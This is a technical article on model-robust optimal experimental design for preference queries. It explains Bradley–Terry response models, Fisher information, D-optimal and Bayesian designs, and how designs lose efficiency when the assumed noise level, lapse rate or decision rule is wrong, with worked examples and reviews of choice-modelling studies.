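# Model-robust optimal experimental design for preference queries

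## How questions are chosen from a model of the answers

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics for choosing measurements in advance so that a limited number of them determines the unknown quantities as precisely as possible. Researchers apply it to *preference queries*, which ask a person to choose between two or more options. Each answer takes somebody's time, so researchers want to ask the questions that reveal the most. But predicting how much a question will reveal requires an assumption about how people answer, and a set of questions that is ideal under one assumption can be nearly worthless under another. Model-robust design is the search for sets of questions that stay informative under several such assumptions.

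Preference queries are used in reward learning, among other fields. A reward function scores everything a system might do, and the system then searches for behaviour with a high score. Few people can write down a function that captures what they want, so researchers let the system infer it from people's choices. A robot might show someone two trajectories (complete courses of movement) and ask which is better. Often the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as how much of the path crosses a rug and whether it reaches the goal, with unknown weights. In this case, an error-free answer cuts the space of possible weights in two and removes one half, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*.

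### The response model

Real answers contain errors. A *response model* gives the probability of each answer, given the reward of the options. The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians also call the logit model for pairs. In it the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference of their rewards, so that

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

*The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) traces the Bradley-Terry model to a ranking of chess players and an analysis of taste tests on pork. Work on reward learning adds a *noise level*, β, which multiplies the reward difference inside the logistic function σ. Despite its name, a higher noise level means more consistent answers. When the rewards differ by 1, a person picks the better option 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time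 at β = 3. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option.

Jeon and colleagues derive this formula by supposing that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. Among all patterns of choice with that shortfall, the formula gives the one with the greatest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the shortfall itself. That makes it a reasonable default, but the derivation is not evidence that people answer this way. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses optimal design to pick comparisons of trajectories, and proves its guarantees under the Bradley–Terry model, which it lists as an assumption.

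### Fisher information, D-optimality and efficiency

The simplest example of how a response model selects questions has one feature and one reward weight, w, whose true value is 1. *Question strength*, x, is the size of the feature difference between the two options. If A is the option with more of the feature, the probability of choosing A is σ(βwx), which equals σ(βx) at the true weight.

*Fisher information* measures how sharply the answers to a question pin down the unknown parameters. For a single parameter it is the expected square of the slope of the log-probability of the answer:

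I(w) = E[(∂ log p(y | w, x)/∂w)²],

where y is the answer. If a small change in w would visibly change how people answer, the information is high. For the Bradley–Terry model with noise level β it works out, at w = 1, to

g(z) = z² σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), with z = βx.

The factor z² in this expression grows with the feature difference, because a larger difference magnifies the effect of any change in w. The factor σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the variance of the answer, which shrinks as the answer becomes more predictable. Their product peaks at about 0.439 near z = 2.4, where the person picks A in 92% of cases, so the most informative question is fairly easy. An even split would require x = 0, and comparing two options with the same feature value gives no information about that feature's weight.

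Information from independent answers adds up, so the standard error of the estimated weight after n answers is roughly 1/√(n·g(z)). For a hundred questions at the peak of g, that is about 0.15.

With several weights the information becomes a matrix. If a design puts a share s_i of the questions on a feature difference x_i, now a vector, its information matrix per question is

M = Σ s_i β² σ_i(1 − σ_i) x_i x_iᵀ,

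where σ_i is the probability of choosing the first option in question i. Matrices have no natural order from worse to better, so a designer needs a single number to maximise. A *D-optimal design* is the set of questions that maximises the determinant of M, and geometrically it gives the region of plausible weights the smallest volume. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, call this the most widely used criterion. They define the *efficiency* of a design ξ against the best design ξ* for the same model as

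Eff(ξ) = (det M(ξ)/det M(ξ*))^(1/p),

where p is the number of parameters. The root makes the figure easy to convert: a design with 50% efficiency requires twice as many trials for the same precision, and in general the number of questions grows by the inverse of the efficiency. With one parameter the formula reduces to a ratio of two values of g.

### Expected information gain

Reward-learning systems that hold a probability distribution over the weights often use another measure. *Expected information gain* is the average reduction in uncertainty about the parameters that a question promises under the assumed model. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits the idea to a paper by Lindley of 1956. In the form that Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, use for computation, it reads

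EIG(x) = E[log p(y | w, x) − log p(y | x)].

The average is taken over the weights that the prior allows and the answers that the response model predicts for each, and p(y | x) is the probability of an answer when w is unknown. By this measure, a good question is one whose answer the system cannot predict but could predict if it had the right weight. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives the same quantity from a forecasting problem. An experimenter spreads probability over the possible parameter values and is scored by the logarithm of the probability placed on the true one. The expected information gain is how much seeing the answer is expected to raise that score.

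Suppose that w is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, and that β = 1. The system starts with one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss. Its best question has a strength near 2.5 and is expected to yield 0.076 bits of information. If β is really 3, the expected yield of the same question is only about 0.012 bits, even when the system interprets the answer with the correct β. A question about a third as strong would still yield 0.076 bits on average.

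So averaging over the weights does not remove the dependence on the response model. Rainforth and colleagues call this dependence arguably unavoidable, since a designer is reasoning about data that do not yet exist. They advise that a heuristic can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

### Why the best question depends on the unknown

In the one-weight example, the best strength solves βwx = 2.4, so x = 2.4/(βw). This depends on w, which the questions are meant to reveal. Statisticians call a design *locally optimal* if it is best for one particular guess of the parameters, an approach Chernoff introduced in 1953. The review *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* notes that, for logistic models in general, the theory gives optimal values of the linear predictor (here βwx), and an experimenter needs good initial guesses of the parameters to turn these values into actual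 settings.

The guess can affect which comparisons are worth making at all. Kahle and colleagues derive D-optimal designs for ranking four options under the Bradley–Terry model. If all four have equal reward, the best design compares all six pairs equally often. If the rewards lie far apart, it compares only neighbours in the ranking, because the answers to other comparisons are too predictable. For equally spaced rewards with β = 1, their inequalities imply that the neighbours-only design is optimal once the gap between neighbours reaches about 1.06, where the person prefers the better neighbour 74% of the time. At a gap of 2, the even spread over six pairs has an efficiency of 61%, so it needs 1.6 times as many comparisons as the neighbours-only design. If the options are in fact equal, the neighbours-only design has an efficiency of 79%.

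One way around the problem is to assume indifference, so that all weights are zero. *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) notes that the logit model's information matrix then coincides with that of an ordinary linear model, which doesn't depend on the unknown weights. In the one-weight example, setting w = 0 makes both answers to any question equally likely and the information β²x²/4, so the strongest available question always looks best. But if w is actually 1, this rule selects questions whose answers are almost certain in advance.

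Schlaginhaufen and colleagues make a related simplification when they summarise past comparisons in a matrix that sums x xᵀ without the factor σ(1 − σ). This keeps the matrix quick to update. The omitted factor appears instead in their bound on regret, the reward lost while the system learns. The bound grows with the square root of κ, the largest value of 1/(σ(1 − σ)) over the comparisons and weights they allow. If z can reach 7.2, κ is at least 1,340 and its square root about 37. This worst-case bound doesn't measure the loss in practice, but it shows that allowing very predictable answers weakens the guarantee.

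### The loss from a wrong noise level

Suppose a designer fixes all the questions in advance, assuming the right weight but the wrong β. The best question for β = 1 has strength 2.4, and the best for β = 3 has strength 0.8. The table shows the result of asking each question to people with each β.

| True β | Question strength x | z = βx | Person picks A | Information about w | Efficiency | Questions needed to match 100 of the best |
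|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 100% | 100 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 69% | 0.137 | 31% | about 320 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 100% | 100 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 99.9% | 0.039 | 9% | about 1,140 |

A designer who mistakes consistent people for noisy ones asks questions that are too strong and needs about 11 times as many. The reverse mistake makes the questions too weak and requires about 3.2 times as many. The first mistake is worse because g falls off almost exponentially when questions are too strong but only as z² when they are too weak. For a smaller error, where beta is off by a factor of two, the efficiency is 42% if the questions are too strong and 58% if they are too weak.

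The factor of 11 probably understates the loss of efficiency. Fisher information describes precision in large samples, but at z = 7.2 only about one answer in 1,340 goes against the better option. There is a 43% chance that none of the 1,140 answers does, in which case the maximum-likelihood estimate of w diverges to infinity.

These figures cover only the choice of questions and assume that the later analysis uses the correct β. If the designer keeps β = 1 in the analysis when the true value is 3, the estimated weight is three times too large, because the answers depend only on the product βw. For the same reason, a system that asks one question at a time can partly correct its choice of questions, because it moves to weaker questions as its estimate of w rises towards 3, but this does not correct the estimate itself. When response models differ in shape, for instance because one adds a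 share of random answers, a change in the weight cannot so easily make up for a wrong noise level.

Other studies of wrong guesses report much smaller losses. Idais (2026), in *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty*, took a logistic model with an intercept and a slope, fixed the design that is optimal when both equal 3, and then let both vary around that value. The fixed design kept more than 99.99% efficiency when each had a variance of 1/3, and 93% to 94% when the variance was about 8.3. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 9% in the table above, because Idais compares the fixed design with the best compromise for someone who is equally unsure of the parameters, while the 9% compares a design with the best one for the truth. As Idais stresses, the results also cover only one model and a limited range of settings, so they cannot show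 that a wrong noise level is harmless in preference queries.

### Where the worry began

Statisticians worried about designs that assume their model is correct long before anyone used such designs to learn rewards. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, proposed assuming that the model is always somewhat incorrect. They divided the error in a fitted curve into variance error, which comes from noisy measurements, and bias error, which comes from fitting a curve of the wrong form. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces only the variance error.

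In Box and Draper's simplest case, an experimenter fits a straight line over the range from −1 to 1 when the true relation is a gentle quadratic. Minimizing variance alone would place the measurements as far apart as possible, even far outside the range, whereas minimizing bias alone would give them a root-mean-square distance from the centre of 0.58, the same as points spread evenly over the range. Box and Draper found that the best distance was 0.62 when variance and bias contributed equally, and only 0.72 when variance contributed four times as much as bias. They concluded that if a designer has to ignore one of the two, it might be better to ignore the variance. This conclusion depends on their notion of a typical experiment, in which the two errors are of similar size, and they admitted that this notion is not very precise.

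Box and Draper also wanted a design to have a good chance of detecting that the model is wrong. Optimal designs often fail to do this. Atkinson and Woods note that designs with only as many distinct settings as parameters provide no way to check the model. In the one-weight example, an extreme case, the optimal design repeats a single question, of strength 2.4, so the data reduce to the share of people who chose A. Nearly any response model with one free parameter can reproduce that share exactly.

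## Listing rival models of the answers and measuring what a wrong one costs

The answers to a single repeated question fit almost any response model, so a designer cannot count on detecting a wrong assumption from the data. Before asking any questions, the designer can instead list the plausible response models and compute how efficient each candidate design would be under each one. This shows which assumptions deserve attention, since some wrong assumptions hardly affect which questions are best, while others make a design nearly useless.

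### Rivals for questions with two options

The most obvious rival to a logit model is the same model with another noise level, which in the one-weight example could multiply the number of questions by 11. A second rival adds a *lapse rate*, λ, the share of answers that people give at random, whatever the question. Someone who clicks without reading picks A half of the time, so that

P(A over B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) σ(βwx).

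Lapses and a low β both make answers less consistent, but they have different effects on strong questions. In the plain logit model, the error rate falls toward zero as questions get stronger. With a lapse rate of 10%, respondents choose the worse option at least 5% of the time, however strong the question. These random errors contain no information about w, and they make it harder to pick out the few errors that do.

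The *probit model* replaces the logistic function σ with the cumulative normal distribution. Its curve, stretched by a factor of 1.7, stays within about one percentage point of the logistic curve. The relative difference is large only in the tails. At z = 7.2, one answer in 1,340 goes against the better option under the logit model, and about one in 86,000 under the stretched probit.

The table shows how the two questions from the earlier example, x = 0.8 and x = 2.4, perform under these rival models. The true weight is 1 throughout, and the analyst knows the lapse rate.

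| Response model | Best question strength | Efficiency of x = 0.8 | Efficiency of x = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, β = 1 | 2.4 | 31% | 100% |
| Logit, β = 1, 10% lapses | 2.0 | 40% | 92% |
| Probit, matched to β = 1 | 2.7 | 21% | 98% |
| Logit, β = 3 | 0.8 | 100% | 9% |
| Logit, β = 3, 10% lapses | 0.65 | 92% | 0.2% |
| Probit, matched to β = 3 | 0.9 | 98% | 0.7% |

If β is 1, a designer who chooses x = 2.4 loses at most 8% by overlooking lapses or by using the logit model instead of the probit. If β is 3, the same oversights matter much more. Lapses cut the efficiency of the strong question from 9% to 0.2%, so it needs about 560 times as many answers as the best question. Checking the rivals one at a time against the original model would miss this, so the list should also include combinations of rivals.

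These efficiencies leave out losses that no design can avoid. With β = 1 and 10% lapses, the information from the best question is 0.270, compared with 0.439 without lapses, so people who lapse that often have to answer about 1.6 times as many questions to provide the same information.

The reward itself can also have the wrong form. Most designs assume that the values of features add up, but two features may *interact*, so that the value of one depends on the other. Suppose two features are each worth 1 alone and still only 1 together. One design compares the first feature with nothing, and then both features with nothing. An analyst who fits an additive reward to the answers will conclude that the second feature is worth 0, and more answers will only make the analyst surer of it. Another design compares each feature alone with nothing. An additive fit then gets both weights right but predicts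 a value of 2 for the pair. Under a model with an interaction term, both designs have an efficiency of zero, because two distinct questions cannot determine three parameters. Designers can add questions about the interaction, and composite designs balance these against the questions about single features.

### Regret and utility give the same answers for pairs

Economists who study choice have a more psychological rival. In a *random regret model*, people minimise the regret of passing over options that are better on some attribute, which is their word for a feature. Van Cranenburgh, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2024), in *On the impact of decision rule assumptions in experimental designs*, give a general formula with an extra parameter for the strength of regret. Setting that parameter to 1 gives the classical version, which Chorus proposed in 2010. The regret of option i is

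R_i = Σ_j Σ_m ln(1 + exp(w_m(x_jm − x_im))),

where j runs over the other options and m over the features. The probability of choosing i is proportional to e^(−R_i).

With only two options, this model gives exactly the same probabilities as the linear logit model. Write a_m = w_m(x_Bm − x_Am) for the advantage of B over A on feature m. The regret of choosing A is then the sum of ln(1 + e^(a_m)), and the regret of choosing B is the sum of ln(1 + e^(−a_m)). Since 1 + e^a = e^a(1 + e^(−a)), taking logarithms gives

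ln(1 + e^a) − ln(1 + e^(−a)) = a.

The difference in regret between A and B is therefore the sum of the a_m, which equals the reward of B minus the reward of A. The log-odds of choosing A are the reward of A minus the reward of B, exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. The extra parameter for the strength of regret cancels in the same way.

Therefore, no number of paired comparisons can show whether people minimise regret in this sense or maximise reward. A designer who asks only about pairs can leave these regret models off the list, since they lead to the same designs and estimates as reward maximisation.

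With three options, the two models differ. For example, if two features each have a weight of 1 and the options score (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), all three have the same reward, so under the logit model people choose each a third of the time. In the P-RRM model, the variant with the strongest aversion to regret, an option's regret is the sum of its shortfalls on each feature against the other options, and its advantages don't reduce it. The first option falls short on the first feature by 1 against the second option and by 2 against the third, so its regret is 3. The third option's regret is also 3, by symmetry, and the middle option's is 2, so under P-RRM people choose the middle option 58% of the time. Researchers call this preference for the middle option the compromise effect.

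### Designs for people who minimise regret

In *On the robustness of efficient experimental designs towards the underlying decision rule* (2018), van Cranenburgh, Rose and Chorus worked out how to construct efficient designs for regret models in stated choice experiments, which are surveys that ask people to choose between hypothetical options. The maximum in the P-RRM formula, max(0, w_m(x_jm − x_im)), makes this difficult because it has a kink. Van Cranenburgh and Collins explain the solution in *New software tools for creating stated choice experimental designs* (2019). A designer usually knows the sign of each weight, since few people want to pay more or travel longer. The designer can then replace each feature with the option's total shortfall against its competitors, which is 3 for the first feature of the first option above. Regret is then a weighted sum of these shortfalls, and the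 model becomes an ordinary logit model with recoded features.

The usual formula for the Fisher information therefore applies. It does not depend on the answers people give, so a computer can evaluate thousands of candidate designs in advance, swapping questions in and out to find the lowest *D-error*, a measure based on the determinant of the inverse information matrix. With the usual scaling for the number of parameters, the ratio of two designs' D-errors is the factor by which the number of answers must grow for the worse design to match the better one.

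Regret designs require more prior knowledge than utility designs. The designer cannot assume that all weights are zero, because the kink is at zero. Published weights mostly come from utility models, and van Cranenburgh and Collins advise multiplying them by 2/J for questions with J options. In the example, this correction lowers the middle option's share from 58% to 49%. Weights from a pilot study also transfer less easily, because regret depends on which other options are offered. A designer who adds an option or changes the price range after the pilot can no longer rely on the pilot's estimates.

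Van Cranenburgh, Rose and Chorus found that a design optimised for utility can be "highly inefficient" when people minimise regret, and that the same is true of a design optimised for regret when people maximise utility. Van Cranenburgh and Collins later measured the losses for a choice between bus, train and car, which differed in travel time and cost. They generated 105 designs with different weights on the two models, running a twelve-hour search for each. For estimating a utility model, the regret designs had an average D-error of 0.274, against 0.229 for the utility designs, a loss of 20%. For estimating a regret model, the utility designs averaged 0.295, and they reported a loss of about 37%. (They give the regret designs' error as both 0.218 and 0.215; the first figure would make the loss 35%.) These losses are far smaller than those from assuming a badly wrong noise level. One reason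 may be that all 105 designs already averaged over a range of possible weights, which tends to spread out the questions.

Van Cranenburgh, Rose and Chorus proposed minimising a weighted sum of the two D-errors when the designer does not know which rule people follow. One such design in the 2019 comparison had a D-error only 3% above that of the best utility design under the utility model, and 7% above that of the best regret design under the regret model. The comparison is favourable because van Cranenburgh and Collins picked out a particularly good compromise. Its D-error for the utility model, 0.228, is even slightly below the average for designs optimised for utility alone. At these settings, chance variation in the search affects D-error about as much as designing for both models does.

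An error about the decision rule can also make a design more sensitive to other errors. In an example with travel time, cost and crowding, van Cranenburgh and Collins took a design optimised for regret and varied the true weights on time and cost. If people maximised utility instead, the design became inefficient when both weights were much larger than expected, even if their ratio was right. Scaling up both weights together is equivalent to raising β for those two features, so people's answers become more consistent. The compromise design stayed efficient at all the weights they tried with the expected ratio, and one that also averaged over the weights was efficient over most of the full range they tried.

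All these calculations assume that people follow the same rule whatever the questions. The 2018 study cast some doubt on this, because among its 106 respondents the model that fitted better was the one the questions had been designed for, whether utility or regret. In a larger follow-up on coastal protection in Germany, with about 3,600 respondents, van Cranenburgh and colleagues found no evidence that utility designs lead people to maximise utility, but compelling evidence that some individual questions prompt utility-like choices and others regret-like ones. If so, a list of fixed response models is itself a simplification, because the choice of questions partly determines which model is right.

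### Simulations of wrong guesses

A design can also fail when the response model is right and only the guessed weights are wrong. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *D-efficient or deficient?*, tested this for a choice between two ways of travelling. The goal was to estimate the value of time, which is how many dollars people would pay to save an hour. They built eight designs of 200 questions each, three of which started from a guess of $20 an hour. For each design, they simulated 400 answers from people whose true value lay anywhere between $0 and $100 an hour.

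The D-optimal design for $20 an hour was the most precise when the true value was between $10 and $30. It became the least efficient below $5 and above $40, and its errors grew rapidly above $50. This happened because most of its questions are near ties for someone who values time at $20 an hour, such as paying $10 to save half an hour. Such ties are possible because a price can offset a saving in time, whereas with one feature only identical options gave an even split. For someone who values time at $60 an hour, that half-hour is worth $30. At the simulation's noise level, this person practically always pays, so we learn only that the value is well above $20.

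Walker and colleagues compared this design with random questions and with an orthogonal design, which varies the features independently. The random questions and the orthogonal design both worked well up to about $80 an hour, as did a design that averaged over guesses with a standard deviation of $12. A design that averaged over guesses with a standard deviation of $6 stopped working well at about $50, as the D-optimal design did. An orthogonal design that left out questions in which one option was both faster and cheaper worked best overall. Identifying those questions requires knowing only the signs of the weights.

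Walker and colleagues also tried using the first 50 or 200 of 1,000 answers to estimate the weights, then designing the remaining questions from the estimates. Compared with a one-stage design that assumed zero weights, this did better when the true value of time was extreme and worse when it was moderate. They warn that the result may depend strongly on the size of the random errors. Their simulated travellers were quite consistent, and less consistent people would still give some informative answers to questions far from a tie.

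The evidence from a more realistic design is weaker. Walker and colleagues also examined a survey about when commuters in Copenhagen leave for work, and multiplied the true weights by up to ten. Changing the weights for arriving early or late raised some standard errors by about 200%, but a random design did about as badly. The random design had a clearer advantage when they changed the weight on travel cost. They recommend efficient designs only to researchers with excellent prior estimates, which is a strong conclusion to draw mainly from a simulation with one unknown weight.

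Ferrini and Scarpa (2005), in *Experimental Designs for Environmental Valuation with Choice-Experiments*, asked what happens when the response model is wrong as well. They simulated people choosing among the status quo and two schemes for improving a rural landscape, with weights from a real survey. Their simplest design, the shifted design, ignores any prior guess of the weights. It takes an orthogonal set of options and forms the alternatives by moving every feature to its next level. They compared it with a D-optimal design for one guess and with two Bayesian designs that averaged over many guesses, one from a vague prior and one from a pilot study.

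When designer and analyst both used the correct logit model, the design from the pilot study did best. With 500 answers, its average error in the value of the most important feature was 8%, against 12% for the shifted design. It also did best when the designer was right but the analyst fitted a needlessly complicated model, with an error of 11% against 18%. In a third case, people's answers followed a model the designer had not foreseen, in which they had a separate attitude to the status quo and their errors for the two schemes were correlated. The shifted design then gave the most accurate estimates, even though the analyst fitted the correct model, and estimation errors grew with the amount of prior information in the design.

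Two of the study's results call for caution. At the assumed weights, the pilot-based design had a D-error about 35% higher than the D-optimal design's, yet it estimated the most important value more accurately at every sample size. An overall measure such as the determinant is therefore not a reliable guide to the error in one particular quantity. The shifted design overestimated the most important value by about 10% even when all the assumptions were correct, and the gap was as large with 500 answers as with 100. This result is harder to explain, because maximum-likelihood estimates from a correct model should approach the truth as data accumulate.

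### Lost efficiency and bias

More answers can make up for a poor design only if the analyst eventually fits the right model. Fitting the wrong model adds what Box and Draper called bias error, which more answers do not reduce.

In the one-weight example with β = 1 and a lapse rate of 10%, the question x = 2.4 keeps about 92% of its efficiency if the analyst includes the lapses in the model. A person with w = 1 picks A in 91.7% of attentive answers but only 87.5% of all answers. An analyst who ignores the lapses therefore solves σ(2.4w) = 0.875 and gets a weight of 0.81, which is 19% too low. The estimate is 11% too low with x = 0.8 and 71% too low with x = 10. A strong question makes the bias worse because the plain model predicts almost no errors for it, and only a much smaller weight can account for the 5% that occur.

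Robust design can limit the bias from ignoring lapses, but only a change in the analysis can remove it. The most efficient question for people who lapse, x = 2.0, still leads to an estimate 16% too low if the analyst ignores the lapses. Splitting the questions equally between x = 0.8 and x = 2.4 makes it 17% too low. Very weak questions bring the bias down towards 10% but never below it, and they provide hardly any information.

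The wrong analysis, which ignores lapses, also looks more precise than the right one. After 100 answers to x = 2.4, its standard error is about 0.13, compared with 0.20 for the model with lapses. Below roughly 70 answers, it has the smaller mean squared error, because the reduction in variance outweighs the bias. Box and Draper's balance between bias and variance therefore depends on the number of answers. After 10,000 answers, the bias of 0.19 is 15 times the standard error.

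Underestimating every weight by the same factor would not change the ranking of options, but lapses affect the weights unequally if the questions differ in strength. Suppose two features both have a weight of 1, and the designer asks about the first with x = 0.8 and about the second with x = 10. An analyst who ignores lapses estimates the weights as 0.89 and 0.29, so the first feature appears three times as important as the second. A system that maximised a reward with these estimated weights would trade the features off at the wrong rate.

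Something similar happens with real answers. Walker and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which the estimated value of time changed when analysts used only questions from a narrower range of trade-offs. Fosgerau and Börjesson attributed the change to a model that ignored differences between people. Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues used a more complicated model, found that some of the variation remained, and concluded that people's preferences themselves vary with the questions.

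Including lapses in the analysis is straightforward when their rate is known. When it is unknown, the lapse rate is a *nuisance parameter*, meaning that it affects the answers but isn't what the analyst wants to learn. Repeating x = 2.4 cannot separate the lapse rate from the weight, because if 87.5% of answers are A, a weight of 1 with 10% lapses fits as well as a weight of 0.81 with none. A few questions at x = 10 would separate them, even though they provide almost no direct information about w. At x = 10, people who never lapse would choose A almost every time, while people who lapse 10% of the time would choose it in 95% of cases.

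## Averaging a design over several models

A designer who has listed several response models can choose questions by averaging over the list. The designer can average over one model's unknown parameter values, average a measure of design quality over several models, or average the models' predictions to make one combined model. Papers describe these methods in similar words, but they can lead the designer to choose quite different questions.

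### Averaging over parameter values

The best question in a logit model depends on the weight that the question is meant to reveal. *Bayesian D-optimality* deals with this by averaging over a prior distribution π(w) of the weights. Mao and Kessels (2026), in *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies*, write the criterion as

D_B = ∫ log det M(X, w) π(w) dw,

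where M(X, w) is the Fisher information matrix of the set of questions X when the weights are w. In practice, a computer draws a sample of weights from the prior, calculates the log-determinant for each and takes the mean.

Information has units, so its scale can differ between models, and the logarithm keeps this difference from affecting the choice of design. Suppose that β is known to be 1, and that w is either 1 or 3 with equal probability. The information about w is g(wx)/w², so the best question at w = 3 provides only a ninth of the information that the best question provides at w = 1. Maximizing the average of the raw information therefore almost ignores the larger weight. It gives a strength of x = 2.35, which has an efficiency of 10% if w is 3. Minimizing the average of the raw variances gives x = 0.93, because the variance at w = 3 dominates the average, and this strength has an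 efficiency of 40% if w is 1. Averaging the logarithm of the information gives x = 1.19, because the factor of nine becomes an additive constant that doesn't affect the choice.

### Averaging a criterion over models

Läuter proposed in 1974 to average a design criterion over a whole class of models. Each model keeps its own information matrix and its own best design, and the designer maximises

Σ_m π_m log Eff_m(ξ),

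where Eff_m(ξ) is the efficiency of the design ξ under model m and π_m is the weight given to that model.

In the one-weight example, let w be 1 and let β be 1 or 3 with equal probability. The best strength is 2.4 when β is 1 and 0.8 when β is 3. A compromise should lie between these, at a point that depends on what the designer averages.

| Quantity averaged | Best question strength | Efficiency if β = 1 | Efficiency if β = 3 |
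|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.0 | 45% | 92% |
| Log efficiency | 1.19 | 58% | 77% |
| Number of questions needed | 1.25 | 62% | 72% |

In an average of efficiencies, a rise from 5% to 15% counts the same as a rise from 85% to 95%, although the first cuts the number of questions by two thirds and the second by about a tenth. Averaging the log of efficiency gives equal weight to equal proportional changes. On that scale, moving from x = 1.0 to x = 1.19 is worthwhile because efficiency rises by more than a quarter if β is 1 and falls by about a sixth if β is 3. Unlike an ordinary average, a log average also rules out any design that has zero efficiency under a listed model. Averaging the number of questions penalises low efficiency even more heavily and gives nearly the maximin design, which has a strength of 1.32 and an efficiency of 66% for both values of β.

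The right scale depends on the experimenter's goal. An experimenter who pays for each answer and wants to minimise the expected bill for a given precision should average the number of questions. If the budget is fixed, the experimenter may care about proportional gains in precision, which the log scale measures.

### Averaging the likelihoods

The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the observed answers. *Bayesian model averaging* combines the likelihoods themselves, weighted by the probability of each model. With β equal to 1 or 3 at even odds, a single answer then follows

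P(A over B) = ½σ(wx) + ½σ(3wx).

This is a new response model, with its own Fisher information and its own best question. If each answer comes from a different person and half the people have each noise level, the most informative strength is about 2.2. At that strength the consistent people almost always choose A, and nearly all the information comes from the noisy ones. Information changes little near this peak, so x = 1.19 still has an efficiency of 94% under the combined model. If one person answers all the questions, β is the same for every answer, so the analyst has to average the probability of the whole series of answers rather than of each answer separately.

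Designers who use expected information gain can ask how much an answer y reveals about the model m and the parameters θ together. This joint information splits into two parts:

I(θ, m; y) = I(m; y) + I(θ; y | m).

The first term is larger for questions to which the models predict different answers. The second is an average over the models of how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters if that model were known to be the right one. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) uses the joint criterion to choose experiments. It weights each model in this average by its current probability, so a model's parameters stop influencing the choice as the data rule that model out.

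If only the parameters matter, the joint criterion is the wrong one. *Entropy-Based Search Algorithm for Experimental Design* (2010) notes that an experimenter interested in a subset of the unknowns should maximise the information about that subset. Here this is

I(θ; y) = I(θ, m; y) − I(m; y | θ).

The last term is how much the answer would reveal about the model to someone who already knew the parameters. The formula makes sense only if θ means the same thing in every model, as the weight does in the one-weight example.

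Lapses show how much the two criteria can differ. Suppose β is 1, w is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and the person's lapse rate is equally likely to be 0 or 10%. The table gives the expected information from one answer, in bits.

| Question strength | About lapses, I(m; y) | About the weight if lapses are known, I(w; y given m) | Joint | About the weight alone, I(w; y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
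| 2.5 | 0.002 | 0.061 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.0003 |

The very strong question is worth a third as much as the moderate one under the joint criterion, and almost nothing if we count only information about the weight. But both figures are for a single answer in isolation, so they don't include the way a few very strong questions help separate lapses from the weight. Measuring that benefit requires a calculation over several questions at once.

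*Knowing what to know* (2023) traces the joint criterion to Borth, who introduced it in 1975 as "total entropy". The hope in the 2023 paper was that the criterion would strike a good balance between questions about the model and questions about the parameters. In its simulations, however, the criterion had no consistent advantage in selecting the correct model. This is weak evidence against using it to learn parameters, but it suggests that adding the two kinds of information doesn't ensure a useful balance between them.

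### Five choice models in one design

*Incorporating model uncertainty into the generation of efficient stated choice experiments* (Rose, Scarpa and Bliemer, 2009) applied averaging over models to surveys in which the analyst has not yet decided how to analyse the answers. Each respondent would answer 16 questions, each time choosing one of two options with four features each, or neither.

Rose and colleagues used five models. The simplest was the multinomial logit, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. In a mixed logit, some of the weights vary at random between people. An error-components model instead adds a random term that the two real options share, so that some people lean toward choosing neither. They used two versions of both the mixed logit and the error-components model: a panel version, where the random terms stay fixed for each person, and a cross-sectional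 version, where they change from one question to the next. For each model, they specified a separate prior for the parameters, partly as fixed values and partly as distributions. They thus averaged over parameter values within each model and then over the models.

They minimised a weighted average of the five D-errors and tried three sets of weights. One gave each model 0.2. Another gave 0.25 to the two panel models and the cross-sectional error-components model, and 0.125 to the other two. The last gave 0.3 to each panel model, 0.2 to the multinomial logit and 0.1 to each cross-sectional model. (Their text describes this last set as the equal one, but the reported D-errors show that the first was.)

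Each efficiency below is the lowest D-error found for a model divided by the design's D-error under that model. The orthogonal design is the better of the two designs tested.

| Model used in the analysis | Averaged design, equal weights | Design for multinomial logit | Orthogonal design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 93% | 100% | 45% |
| Mixed logit, panel | 95% | 94% | 66% |
| Error components, panel | 97% | 99% | 59% |
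| Mixed logit, cross-sectional | 76% | 64% | 60% |
| Error components, cross-sectional | 89% | 73% | 59% |

Under the multinomial logit, the averaged design performs 7% worse than the multinomial logit design. Its largest gains are under the cross-sectional models, and under the other two models the two designs perform about equally well. Rose and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the multinomial logit design and checking how it performs under the alternatives. This also takes far less computing time, since evaluating one candidate took 0.0015 seconds for the multinomial logit and 400 seconds for the average of all five models. They tried 100,000 candidates for the multinomial logit but only 5,000 for an averaged design, which would still take about 23 days at 400 seconds each.

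The analyst's choice of model affects the required sample size much more than the design does. Rose and colleagues calculated that, with the equal-weight design, 7 respondents would be enough to make every parameter of the multinomial logit statistically significant, while the cross-sectional mixed logit would need 194. The best design for the cross-sectional mixed logit would still need 147.

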